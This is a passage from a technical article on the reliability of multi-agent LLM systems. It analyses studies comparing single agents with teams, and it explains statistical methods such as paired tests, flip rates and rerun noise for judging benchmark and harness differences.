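A formula based on length and an average p can't explain why voting fails at 255 moves but works at 288. The 15-piece puzzle contains a few positions where GPT-5.2 is wrong more than half the time, so voting selects the wrong move. LEAD has the model predict eight moves ahead from both the current position and the preceding ones, then combines the overlapping predictions. A move that is hard to find as the first of a sequence is often easier when the model starts from an earlier position.

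### Hybrids

Suppose that a task splits into five subtasks, each with p = 0.6. The system makes three attempts at each, a perfect check picks out a right one, and a final call merges the results correctly 90% of the time. A subtask succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936, and the whole task with

0.936⁵ × 0.9 = 65%.

One unchecked pass through the five subtasks, with no merging step, succeeds 0.6⁵ ≈ 8% of the time, so the factor is 8.3. The next table shows how much of that factor remains under looser assumptions. "Mixed" subtasks have p = 0.9 or p = 0.3 with equal probability, so the average is still 0.6. The imperfect check accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones.

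| Arrangement | Success | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Equal subtasks, perfect check | 65% | 8.3 |
| Equal subtasks, imperfect check | 43% | 5.5 |
| Mixed subtasks, perfect check | 35% | 4.5 |
| Mixed subtasks, imperfect check | 25% | 3.2 |
| Three unchecked passes, perfect check at the end only | 22% | 2.8 |

The last row uses as many subtask attempts as the others, 15 in all, but checks only complete results. Most of the ideal hybrid's advantage over it comes from catching errors before they can spoil the rest of the task. So a hybrid needs a check that works on unfinished pieces. Sunkaraneni and colleagues note that a test of finished outputs, such as a project's test suite, may give no information about which intermediate step to keep.

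The merging step also limits the result. Because it succeeds 90% of the time, the whole system can succeed at most 90% of the time, even with unlimited attempts at the subtasks. Once each subtask succeeds 94% of the time, raising the merge's success rate from 90% to 100% adds about 7 percentage points to the system's success rate.

A designer who doubts the independence assumptions can use a cautious bound instead. If each stage fails with probability at most δ when all earlier stages have succeeded, the whole task fails with probability at most the sum of the δs, however the errors are related. For the ideal hybrid, the sum is 5 × 0.064 + 0.1 = 0.42, which guarantees a success rate of at least 58%, not far below the 65% calculated with independence. The guarantee requires each δ to hold for every correct state that the earlier stages could produce. A tester therefore has to measure the stages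 on inputs from the running system, because clean examples prepared by hand may be easier.

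## What a controlled comparison of single agents and teams found

Agents in a team have to divide the work, brief one another and merge their results. Every message uses tokens and may leave out something important. The formulas for chains and votes assume that combining model calls adds little overhead, so only experiments can show whether a team's benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

Researchers at Google and MIT published the first version of the largest controlled comparison so far in December 2025. It covered 180 configurations, each combining a model, a team design and a benchmark. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) presents the comparison as a challenge to the assumption that more agents are better. A later version of the comparison has 260 configurations, and the extra data weaken some of the original conclusions.

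### Five designs, nine models, six benchmarks

The researchers gave the same models the same tools and prompts and changed only how the agents worked together:

- *Single*: one agent works in a loop, for up to ten iterations per task.
- *Independent*: three agents work in parallel without communicating, and a final step joins their outputs.
- *Centralised*: an orchestrator delegates work to three sub-agents for up to five rounds and combines what they return.
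- *Decentralised*: three agents debate for three rounds and try to reach a consensus.
- *Hybrid*: an orchestrator directs the sub-agents, which can also send each other some messages.

The centralised design already combines series and parallel calls, because its rounds run in series and its sub-agents run in parallel. "Hybrid" therefore has a narrower meaning here than a combination of the two.

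The nine models were three each from OpenAI (up to GPT-5), Google (up to Gemini 2.5 Pro) and Anthropic (up to Claude Sonnet 4.5). Four benchmarks had 50 to 100 tasks each. Finance-Agent consists of questions an entry-level analyst might research, PlanCraft involves crafting items in Minecraft, BrowseComp-Plus requires facts from several websites, and Workbench covers office tasks such as managing email and calendars. The later version added 20 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Sonnet 3.7 by then, and the averages for these two benchmarks include Gemini 3 Flash instead.

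To keep the comparison fair, the researchers aimed to give each team the same maximum number of iterations in total as a single agent, so each team member had fewer.

### Large gains in finance, large losses in Minecraft

The table shows success rates averaged over the models, with the change relative to the single agent in brackets.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
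| Finance-Agent | 34.9% | Centralised, 63.1% (+80.8%) | Independent, about 55% (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | Decentralised, 34.7% (+9.2%) | Independent, about 21% (−35%) |
| Workbench | 62.9% | Decentralised, 66.4% (+5.6%) | Independent, about 56% (−11%) |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+1.7%) | Centralised, 27.8% (−19.2%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2.1%) | Independent, 44.4% (−14.9%) |
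| PlanCraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39.1%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70.0%) |

With the single agent as the baseline, the amplification factor ranges from 1.8 for a centralised team on Finance-Agent to 0.3 for independent agents on PlanCraft. Some of the results in between are very close to the baseline. On Terminal-Bench, independent agents succeeded in 63 of 180 attempts (nine models with 20 tasks each) and single agents in 62. On SWE-bench Verified, every team did slightly worse than the single agent, but the hybrid team solved 92 bugs to the single agent's 94.

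The relative change in score from using a team instead of a single agent averaged −0.3% over all benchmarks and team designs. Averages of ratios can mislead, but the average scores were also close, at 45.5% for the single agent, 46.1% for decentralised teams and about 44% for centralised ones. No team design was clearly better across all benchmarks, and the choice of task mattered far more than the choice of design.

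### How to craft a diorite wall

The researchers looked at the logs to find out why PlanCraft and Finance-Agent gave such different results. One PlanCraft task is to craft a wall out of diorite, a type of stone. A single agent needs three steps. It looks up the recipe (six blocks of diorite in a two-by-three pattern), moves the blocks into the crafting grid and crafts the wall.

A centralised team split this among three agents. One researched the recipe, another checked the inventory, and the third did the crafting. Researching the recipe takes a single lookup, and checking the inventory was pointless because every agent could already see it. Only the crafting agent's work was necessary, but the orchestrator still had to write instructions and read reports for all three. The steps also depend on each other, so the agents could not save time by working in parallel.

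On Finance-Agent, a single agent would search for news about a merger, then search company filings, then spend several more turns following up leads one at a time. A team could assign the news, the filings and the effects on the business to separate agents, none of which had to wait for another's result. The orchestrator then had more material to combine.

The PlanCraft loss therefore came partly from forcing teams to divide work that there was no good reason to divide. An orchestrator free to craft the wall itself could have avoided most of the loss. The experiment shows how much a fixed team structure can hurt performance on an unsuitable task, but a product that starts sub-agents only when it needs them may lose much less.

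### The teams had more to spend

The researchers say all the designs used the same total number of reasoning tokens, 4,800 per trial on average, but their other figures contradict this.

| Design | Turns per task | Increase over single agent | Successes per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 7.2 | – | 67.7 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 42.4 |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 23.9 |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 21.5 |
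| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 13.6 |

The percentages in the third column are exactly the increases in the number of turns, though the researchers describe them as token overhead. Token use differed too, as the last column shows. The hybrid team's average success rate (45.2%) was close to the single agent's (46.6%), so if it had only a fifth as many successes per token, it must have used almost five times as many tokens. The stated iteration limits also differed, since three sub-agents with three iterations in each of five rounds can take 45 iterations, compared with ten for the single agent.

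Teams did worse on PlanCraft and SWE-bench Verified even though they probably used more compute, so those losses are convincing. They did better on Finance-Agent, but they probably used more compute there too, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from coordination. A single agent with 30 iterations might have found many of the same documents. The overhead figures are averages over several benchmarks, so they don't show how much extra compute the teams used on Finance-Agent.

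The independent design also joined the agents' outputs in its last step without comparing them or taking a vote. Its poor results are weak evidence about parallel attempts in general, since a simple majority vote has often matched or beaten debate using the same amount of compute. The study had no voting arm, which would have been the natural control for the decentralised teams.

### The 45% threshold

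The study's best-known rule is that teams stop helping once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. It comes from a regression equation that predicts each configuration's success rate from the model's strength, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single-agent score and several measures of coordination.

If n is the number of agents and P the single-agent score, the part of the equation that matters here is

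0.040 · log(1 + n) − 0.236 · P · log(1 + n),

with both quantities standardised, meaning measured in standard deviations from their average. Adding agents helps as long as 0.040 − 0.236P is positive, which requires P to be below 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17. The researchers convert this to a success rate of about 45%.

The threshold could be well above or below 45%, because the 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient, 0.040, runs from −0.074 to 0.155. The second coefficient, −0.236, reflects the decline in teams' usefulness as P rises. Its p-value is 0.004 in the basic analysis, but 0.105 when the researchers account for the correlation between results from the same benchmark.

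The researchers still call this saturation effect their most robust finding, because the single-agent score remains significant after that correction. But the single-agent score is a separate term in the equation from the saturation effect. Its coefficient is positive, which means that teams tend to do well where single agents do well. This is unsurprising and isn't evidence for or against saturation.

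The two added benchmarks provide better evidence. In eight cases, a model working alone scored above 45% on one of them, and in seven of these no team scored higher. If teams were just as good as single agents, this would be unlikely, because the best of four teams would usually beat the single agent by luck. Luck also makes the gains hard to interpret where the single agent scored below 45%. GPT-5-nano went from 5% to 35% on SWE-bench Verified in its best teams, which is probably a real improvement, but many of the other gains were one or two tasks out of 20. A typical score on these benchmarks has a confidence interval of 20 points either way.

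The averages also include exceptions. On Workbench, single agents scored 62.9%, and decentralised teams still gained 3.5 points. For OpenAI's models on Finance-Agent, the study reports a rise from 46.5% to 79% with a centralised team, which would be a striking exception. However, its centralised scores for the three model families average 72%, not the 63.1% it reports overall, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong.

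A reasonable rule of thumb is to expect less from a team when a single agent already does well, but the decision to build a team shouldn't depend on the exact figure of 45%.

### Do more tools make teams worse?

Kim and Liu report that coordination overhead rises disproportionately when a task involves many tools, such as 16 or more. Their evidence is a regression term that multiplies the number of tools by a design's efficiency, which is its success rate divided by its relative number of turns. The term's coefficient is −0.096, and its p-value is 0.002 before the correction for related results and 0.205 after it.

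The correction matters so much because the number of tools varies only between benchmarks, so there are effectively six data points. Workbench has 16 tools, and no other benchmark has more than seven. Decentralised teams did better than single agents on Workbench. Centralised teams lost 19% on Terminal-Bench, which has two tools.

The sign of the coefficient is also a problem. It is negative, which means that efficiency helps less when there are more tools. Single agents are by far the most efficient design, so this term by itself favours teams on tool-heavy tasks. Another term, which multiplies tools by overhead, has the sign the researchers' explanation requires, but it isn't significant (p = 0.211). The study therefore doesn't establish a tool penalty.

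### Two kinds of error amplification

Another widely quoted result is that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by only 4.4. These factors cannot be ratios of failure rates, because single agents failed on 53% of the tasks in the original four benchmarks and no team could fail 17 times as often.

One of the study's two measures, task-level error amplification, is the team's error rate divided by the single agent's. The researchers put it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3, but their published average success rates give about 1.2 for independent agents and about 1.0 for the other three designs. The ratio also depends heavily on the task. For centralised teams on Finance-Agent it is 0.57, so these teams failed little more than half as often as single agents.

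*Trace-level* error amplification is an estimate, based on the tokens in the logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. It is 4.4 for centralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams, 7.8 for decentralised teams and 17.2 for independent agents. The high value for independent agents is puzzling, because they don't coordinate, and the study's own error classification puts their coordination failure rate at 0%.

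The trace-level measure also does little to explain which designs succeed. In the regression, neither the measure itself (p = 0.658) nor its interaction with the number of tools (p = 0.332) is significant. Its interaction with the single-agent score has a p-value of 0.022, which is not significant after correcting for the 19 coefficients tested.

The underlying idea that an orchestrator can catch mistakes has more direct support. Errors in which an agent ignored something already established occurred at rates of 8.3% in centralised teams and 24.1% in independent ones. The hybrid design had the most coordination failures, at 12.4%, apparently because its communication rules were too complicated. The task-level measure is best for most purposes because it counts failed tasks.

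### How well the equation predicts

The equation explains about 37% of the variation in success rates (R² = 0.373) on configurations left out when fitting it. R² was 0.513 in the first version, so adding two benchmarks made the predictions noticeably worse. A simpler equation with only the strength of the model, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the coordination measures add almost nothing to the accuracy. This isn't surprising, because each coordination measure has one fixed value per design, and five designs are too few to separate the effects of the measures.

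The researchers also report that the equation picks the best design for 87% of held-out configurations. These come from the same benchmarks as the data used to fit it. A harder test used three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus:

| Model | Single agent | Hybrid (predicted best) | Actual best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 39% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 44% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 40% | 48% |

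The equation predicted that the hybrid design would be best for all three models and was wrong each time. For GPT-5.2, using the hybrid design would have been worse than using a single agent. Someone choosing a design for a new model would do better to run a small trial of each design than to rely on the equation.

The study's advice on team size is similarly uncertain. The number of turns grows roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7, and the researchers conclude that beyond three or four agents a fixed budget leaves too little for each. But in their test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when teams built web applications, tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents. That figure measures only token use, and the total still rose with every added agent.

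### A small team against a larger model

Another way to judge a team is to compare it with a bigger model. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, using open Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. In their team, an orchestrator sent subtasks to a web searcher, a programmer and a file reader. Only the orchestrator planned, and it worked from a shared store of short notes instead of a full history.

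They also ran the 8-billion-parameter model alone with the same tools, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the team from the effect of the tools. The scores are percentages. Reasoning was switched on for the single agents and the orchestrator.

| Benchmark | 8B alone with tools | 8B team | 32B alone with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 21.8 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
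| AIME (competition maths) | 40.0 | 55.0 | 45.0 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 45.5 | 58.6 | 60.1 |
| MuSiQue (facts in several steps) | 13.0 | 14.0 | 15.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 |

The small team beat the larger model on AIME, tied with it on GAIA and did worse on the other three benchmarks. The conference abstract of *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* says that small teams "consistently outperform" much larger models, which is a stronger claim than these results support. The full paper says only that small teams can outperform much larger models.

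On GAIA, reasoning and tools accounted for most of the improvement. The 8B model scored 4.8% with neither, 8.5% with reasoning and 21.8% with both, and forming a team added only 1.2 points. On AIME and GPQA, the team added 15 and 13 points over the same model with the same tools. Żywot and colleagues found that teams used 43% fewer tokens than the single agent with reasoning, so extra token use probably doesn't explain these gains. The short notes might explain them, since the single agent had to reread its entire history at every turn. Giving a single agent the same notes would have tested this.

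Researchers also disagree about which part of a team needs the stronger model. Żywot and colleagues conclude that the orchestrator matters most. With an 8B reasoning model as orchestrator, they got almost the same GAIA score from sub-agents with 1.7 billion parameters (23.0%) as from sub-agents with 32 billion (23.6%). The Google and MIT researchers concluded from centralised teams on BrowseComp-Plus that the sub-agents matter more. GPT-5-nano directing GPT-5 scored 21%, compared with 19% for GPT-5 directing GPT-5-nano, and the equivalent differences for Claude and Gemini were five points each.

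These differences are small enough to be due to chance. If both conclusions are right, they may differ because the sub-agents in the small-model team mostly carried out a single search or calculation that the orchestrator had specified, while those in the other experiment worked through several iterations before reporting back.

### Equal budgets for thinking

Tran and Kiela (2026) controlled the budget more tightly in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They gave single agents and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. The questions required combining several facts, and none of the agents had tools. The averages below cover four models and two benchmarks.

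| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Step-by-step team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

Teams had an advantage only at a limit of 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. At higher limits, the single agent was best or statistically tied with the best. It also typically used less of its allowance than teams did, so the comparison if anything favored teams. The one possible exception was debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models. It scored three to five points above the standard single agent on the harder benchmark at every limit from 500 tokens up, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

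Tran and Kiela explain the pattern with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that team members pass on. If the messages are produced from C alone, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. An ideal single agent that reads everything will therefore do at least as well as an ideal one that reads only the messages.

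Real models don't use all the information in their input. To test whether this can give teams an advantage, Tran and Kiela damaged the input to Qwen3-30B. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent was still ahead of the step-by-step team. When they replaced 70%, the team was clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic did not put the team ahead. So teams can help a model that doesn't reliably pick out the relevant information, but in this experiment they did so only when the input was severely damaged.

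The two approaches also failed on different questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens, only the single agent was right on 124 of 1,175 questions, only the team was right on 72, and both were right on 265. A perfect judge choosing between their answers would have scored 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent. With twice the tokens, running both and choosing well between their answers might therefore work better than using one design.

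### Anthropic's scores for one Claude and for several

Anthropic publishes scores for single agents and teams on the web-search benchmark BrowseComp. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from its system card, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and safety. R&D World (2026) collected the figures for the two later models from the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.

| Model | Single agent | Team | Gain in points | Share of the remaining gap closed |
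|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% | 2.8 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 4.2 | 27% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 5.3 | 44% |

All three models gained from a team even though their single-agent scores were far above 45%, and the gain was larger for the newer models. Three models from one company are too few to establish a trend, but they show that the 45% threshold doesn't apply everywhere.

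The scores for Opus 4.6 include a correction for answers that the model reached in unintended ways. Anthropic marked three such answers by the single agent as wrong without rerunning the questions. For 11 such answers by the team, Anthropic blocked the sources and reran the questions, and the team still got eight right. This difference in treatment slightly favours the team, but three answers are worth only about 0.24 points, so it can't explain the team's gain of 2.8 points.

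The budget is a bigger concern. Natural20's *mythos 5 just got released*, a newsletter issue about the system card, reports that teams gave the best combinations of score and waiting time. But agents that work in parallel can finish sooner while using many more tokens, so a faster team isn't necessarily cheaper. The Decoder reported that an earlier research system, in which several agents searched in parallel under a lead agent, outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% in Anthropic's internal tests. Tran and Kiela point out that Anthropic attributed much of the advantage of such teams to extra computation.

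Anthropic has since extended these tests beyond web search. Its system card for Claude Opus 5 includes team evaluations on BrowseComp and ProgramBench, a programming benchmark. The later card for Mythos 5.1 includes only the ProgramBench evaluation.

The theorem about messages assumes that all agents start with the same information, so the gains on BrowseComp don't contradict it. Agents searching the web find pages that a single agent might never have opened, and their messages can contain facts missing from the single agent's input. The same is true of Finance-Agent, where teams gained most, but not of PlanCraft, where every agent could see the whole inventory. But a single agent with the whole team's token budget could also open more pages.

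## Telling a real gain from a rerun

Many of the differences between single agents and teams were only one or two tasks out of 20. Differences that small can appear without any change to the system, because an agent that attempts the same tasks twice rarely solves exactly the same ones. A *rerun*, which repeats the same tasks with the same model and harness, shows how much of a measured gain could be luck. Most published comparisons run each system only once, which leaves the variation between runs unmeasured.

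### How much identical runs differ

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, at two temperature settings, and repeated each of the 12 combinations ten times. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart. Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym harness, for example, scored between 21.4% and 26.4%. A developer who tested it once before and once after a change that had no effect could have reported a gain of five points.

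Setting the temperature to 0 makes the model always pick the most likely token, but scores still varied between runs at least as much as at the normal setting. Rounding differences in parallel computation can still tip the choice between two nearly equal tokens, and one different token affects everything after it. In two runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning about a bug in Django, a web framework. One run then searched a single file and put the repair in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory and fixed the bug. One model's average score also fell from 31.4% at the normal setting to 20.4% at temperature 0.

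The amount of noise depends on the tasks. In *ContractBench* (2026), a benchmark with strict time and rate limits, repeated runs agreed completely for 86.6% of model-task pairs, and eight of the 33 tasks caused most of the disagreement. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested 432 configurations of a research agent on four scientific tasks. The configurations differed in instructions, time limit and model size, among other things, but about 54% of the variation in scores among genuine attempts came from repeating the same configuration. Testers therefore need to measure the noise on their own tasks.

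### Comparing two harnesses task by task

A sound comparison has five steps:

1. Run each configuration (one model in one harness with fixed settings) at least twice on the same tasks.
2. Pair the results by task.
3. Count the *flips*, the tasks that succeed in one run and fail in the other, both between harnesses and between reruns.
4. Put an interval on the difference in pass rate.
5. State the smallest difference that this set of tasks could reliably detect.

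Liu and Han's runs of Claude Opus 5.5 show how steps 2 to 4 work. On 391 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the model solved 372 in Claude Code and 364 in mini-SWE-agent. The two harnesses had different outcomes on just 14 tasks, with 11 solved only in Claude Code and three only in mini-SWE-agent. If the harnesses were equally good, each of those tasks would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur 5.7% of the time (McNemar's exact test). Because Liu and Han compared three pairs of harnesses, which makes a lopsided result more likely to turn up by chance, they corrected the 5.7% to 17%.

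If b tasks succeed only in the first harness and c only in the second, out of n tasks, the difference is (b − c) / n, and its standard error is about

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

Here the difference is 2.0 points with a standard error of 0.95, for a 90% interval of about 0.5 to 3.6 points. (Liu and Han use a slightly more careful method and get 0.4 to 3.9.) Someone who knew only the two totals would have to treat them as unrelated samples and would get an interval of −0.7 to 4.8. Pairing narrows the interval because both harnesses tend to succeed on the same easy tasks and fail on the same hard ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing wherever practicable, since it requires no extra runs.

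With several runs per harness, the tester should average each task's results before taking the difference. Treating two runs of 45 tasks as 90 independent tasks makes the interval too narrow. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) avoids this error by using a bootstrap. Its experiment had 136 tasks, each run four times in every condition. To get an interval, the researchers drew 136 tasks at random with replacement, kept all the runs of each drawn task together, recalculated the difference, and repeated this 5,000 times.

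Miller describes a similar problem with tasks that come in groups. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. SWE-bench takes all its bugs from 12 projects, so its tasks may not be fully independent either.

### The smallest difference a test can detect

Liu and Han divided the usable tasks of SWE-bench Verified into the 45 that annotators expected to take a programmer at least an hour and the remaining 447, of which they could score 445. In their first round of runs, changing the harness flipped the result on about 14% of tasks.

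On 45 tasks, that is about six flips. If there are five flips, all five will go the same way by chance 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.3% of the time, which misses the usual 5% threshold. With six flips, the figure is 3.1%. A harness therefore needs at least six flips even if it wins all of them, and at this flip rate the chance of getting six or more is only 62%. A true difference of 13 points goes undetected about half the time.

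On 445 tasks, there are about 62 flips. A five-point advantage means winning 22 more of them than the other harness, for example 42 to 20, and the test detects a true difference of about that size four times in five. A rough formula for the smallest difference that a test detects this often is

2.8 × √(d / n),

where d is the flip rate and n the number of tasks. (The 2.8 is 1.96 for significance at 5% plus 0.84 for the 80% chance of detection.) With d = 0.14 and n = 445, it gives 5.0 points, slightly below the exact value of 5.2.

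Liu and Han mention a vendor that advertises a gain of 2.4 points over Claude Code with the same model. At this flip rate, reliably detecting such a gain from single runs would take about 1,900 tasks, nearly four times the number in SWE-bench Verified.

### Seven models in three harnesses

Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and reran five of them in all three harnesses. The table shows how many of the 45 hard tasks each run solved. In two of the Qwen3.8-27B runs, one or two tasks could not be scored.

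| Model | OpenCode | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 11, 10 | 15, 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 | 19, 20 | 17, 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 21, 23 | 22 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 22, 19 | 20, 18 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 23, 24 | 26, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 24, 23 | 21, 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 |

Each harness came first with two of the models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Averaged over the models, the harnesses were within 1.5 points of one another, and every interval included zero. A gap in a single run can disappear in a rerun. In the HY4-Preview row, mini-SWE-agent beat OpenCode by five tasks, or 11 points, in the first run, but all three harnesses solved 24 tasks in the second.

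A single run can be misleading on larger task sets too. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 other tasks, the harnesses differed by at most 0.2 points in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent trailed OpenCode by 3.4 points, a significant difference even after correction. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant. A team that had made only the second run would have reported an effect about twice that size, even with a correct analysis.

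Four of the models ran on the larger set, which gives 12 pairwise comparisons of harnesses. To show that two harnesses are about equally good, the whole interval for their difference has to lie within a stated margin. A non-significant difference isn't enough, because small tests rarely produce significant results. In eight of the 12 comparisons, the 90% interval lay within five points of zero. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2. Liu and Han set the five-point margin after these runs, which is not ideal, but they had started with ten, so the change made their claim harder to support.

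#### The two exceptions

All four comparisons that missed the margin involve OpenCode with a Qwen model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was 8 points behind Claude Code and 9 behind mini-SWE-agent. The likely cause is a limit on the length of a single response. Claude Code hit its limit in 52 attempts and prompted the model to continue. OpenCode doesn't do this, and 34 of its attempts ended at the limit; 33 of those failed. With a higher limit on 73 affected tasks, OpenCode succeeded in 99 of 146 attempts, up from 86. The increase fits this explanation but isn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.076).

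With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs (90% interval 7 to 23). Luck probably inflated this lead, since it was the largest of 21 differences on a set of only 45 tasks. On the other 445 tasks, its lead was under two points. This exception is therefore less secure than the deficit with Qwen3.8-27B, which was measured on ten times as many tasks and has a plausible mechanism.

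Liu and Han also tried giving OpenCode the message that Claude Code uses to make a model continue. They chose 41 tasks on which OpenCode had been cut off mid-response or had left the code unchanged. With the new message, it solved them 63.4% of the time. The unmodified OpenCode, run again on the same tasks, solved them 58.5% of the time, and the difference of five points was not significant. Without this control, the new message would have appeared to raise the success rate from zero.

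#### What equal flip rates can rule out

On the hard tasks, a rerun flipped 13% of outcomes at the median and a change of harness also flipped 13%, while a change of model flipped 26%. Similarly, the sets of files edited in two attempts at a task were about as similar when the harness changed as when it stayed the same, but less similar when the model changed. There was also no sign that any harness reliably won particular tasks. In the pairs of harnesses that Liu and Han tested for this, the two harnesses disagreed on the same task in both runs 12 times. The same harness won both times in five of these cases, and the winner switched in the other seven.

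But equal flip rates are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose a model solves a task with probability a in one harness and b in another. Runs in different harnesses disagree with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a), while two runs in the same harness disagree with probability 2a(1 − a) in the first and 2b(1 − b) in the second. The first probability exceeds the average of the other two by (a − b)². A harness that raised the chance of success by 10 points on every task would therefore add only one point to the flip rate, far too little to notice on 45 tasks.

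Flip rates are good for detecting large differences on individual tasks. Changing the model adds 13 points to the flip rate, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 36 points per task (√0.13 = 0.36). For small, general gains, the intervals from the larger task set are much better evidence.

### More tasks or more runs

A tester with money for 1,000 attempts can spend it on 1,000 tasks or on 500 tasks twice. Miller's formula for the variance of one system's average score is

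(V + W / K) / n,

where n is the number of tasks, K the number of runs, V how much the chance of success varies between tasks, and W the average variance between reruns of one task. If difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. A second run then reduces the variance by a third, twice as many tasks would halve it, and no number of reruns can reduce it by more than two thirds. New tasks are better value, if they exist. Some reruns are still necessary, because with one result per task, as *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, the evaluator can't tell whether further runs would agree.

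When two harnesses are compared, V now measures how much one harness's advantage varies between tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) notes that pairing helps most when rerun noise is larger than the noise from the choice of tasks. Liu and Han's harness swaps changed the results of hardly more tasks than reruns did, so nearly all the noise in their comparison came from rerunning. A second run of every task is then almost as useful as a second set of tasks. Two runs per harness on the 445 tasks should reduce the detectable difference from about 5 points to about 3.5.

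Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs each system needs for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement on SWE-bench Verified. At their median standard deviation of 1.5 points, one run is enough for a 10-point improvement, two for 5 points, nine for 2 points and 36 for 1 point. Before rounding up to whole runs, halving the improvement quadruples the number needed. These figures treat the 500 tasks as fixed, so they apply to which system is better on this benchmark, not to whether it would also be better on other bugs.

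For broader questions, the choice of tasks matters more. Srinivasan's *Deployment decision reliability* (2026) is about how large an evaluation of agents on long tasks should be. According to Liu and Han, it found that general differences between agents explained less than 3% of the variation in outcomes, while agents' strengths and weaknesses on individual tasks explained 7 to 23%. A small set of tasks can therefore favour one agent by accident, and rerunning the same tasks would favour it again.

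Adding more tasks also stops helping at some point. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how reliably 22 benchmarks rank models, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the main uncertainty is that testers have tried only a few harnesses, even infinitely many tasks would raise that reliability by at most 0.097, and testing more harnesses would help more. By contrast, rankings of specific model-harness pairings were already very reliable, at 0.935 or above.

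Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed published results to see whether a tester could save money by running fewer tasks and still reach the full benchmark's verdict on which of two systems is better. A share of the tasks counted as enough if it led to few errors and left no more than a quarter of comparisons without a verdict. By that standard, 15% of the tasks were enough on AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps, 25% on tau-bench and 90% on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Lite, even 95% left too many comparisons without a verdict. Huang used one recorded result per task, so these shares don't show whether the full benchmark's verdict would be the same in a rerun.

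### An interval for the amplification factor

Ratios need a different calculation, because their uncertainty is lopsided. A factor of 2 could easily be 4 but can't be below 0. The usual solution is to work with the logarithm of the factor. If the system solves x₁ of n tasks and the baseline x₀, the standard error of the logarithm is about

√(1/x₁ + 1/x₀ − 2/n).

Multiplying this by 1.96 and taking the exponential gives a number by which to multiply and divide the factor for a 95% interval.

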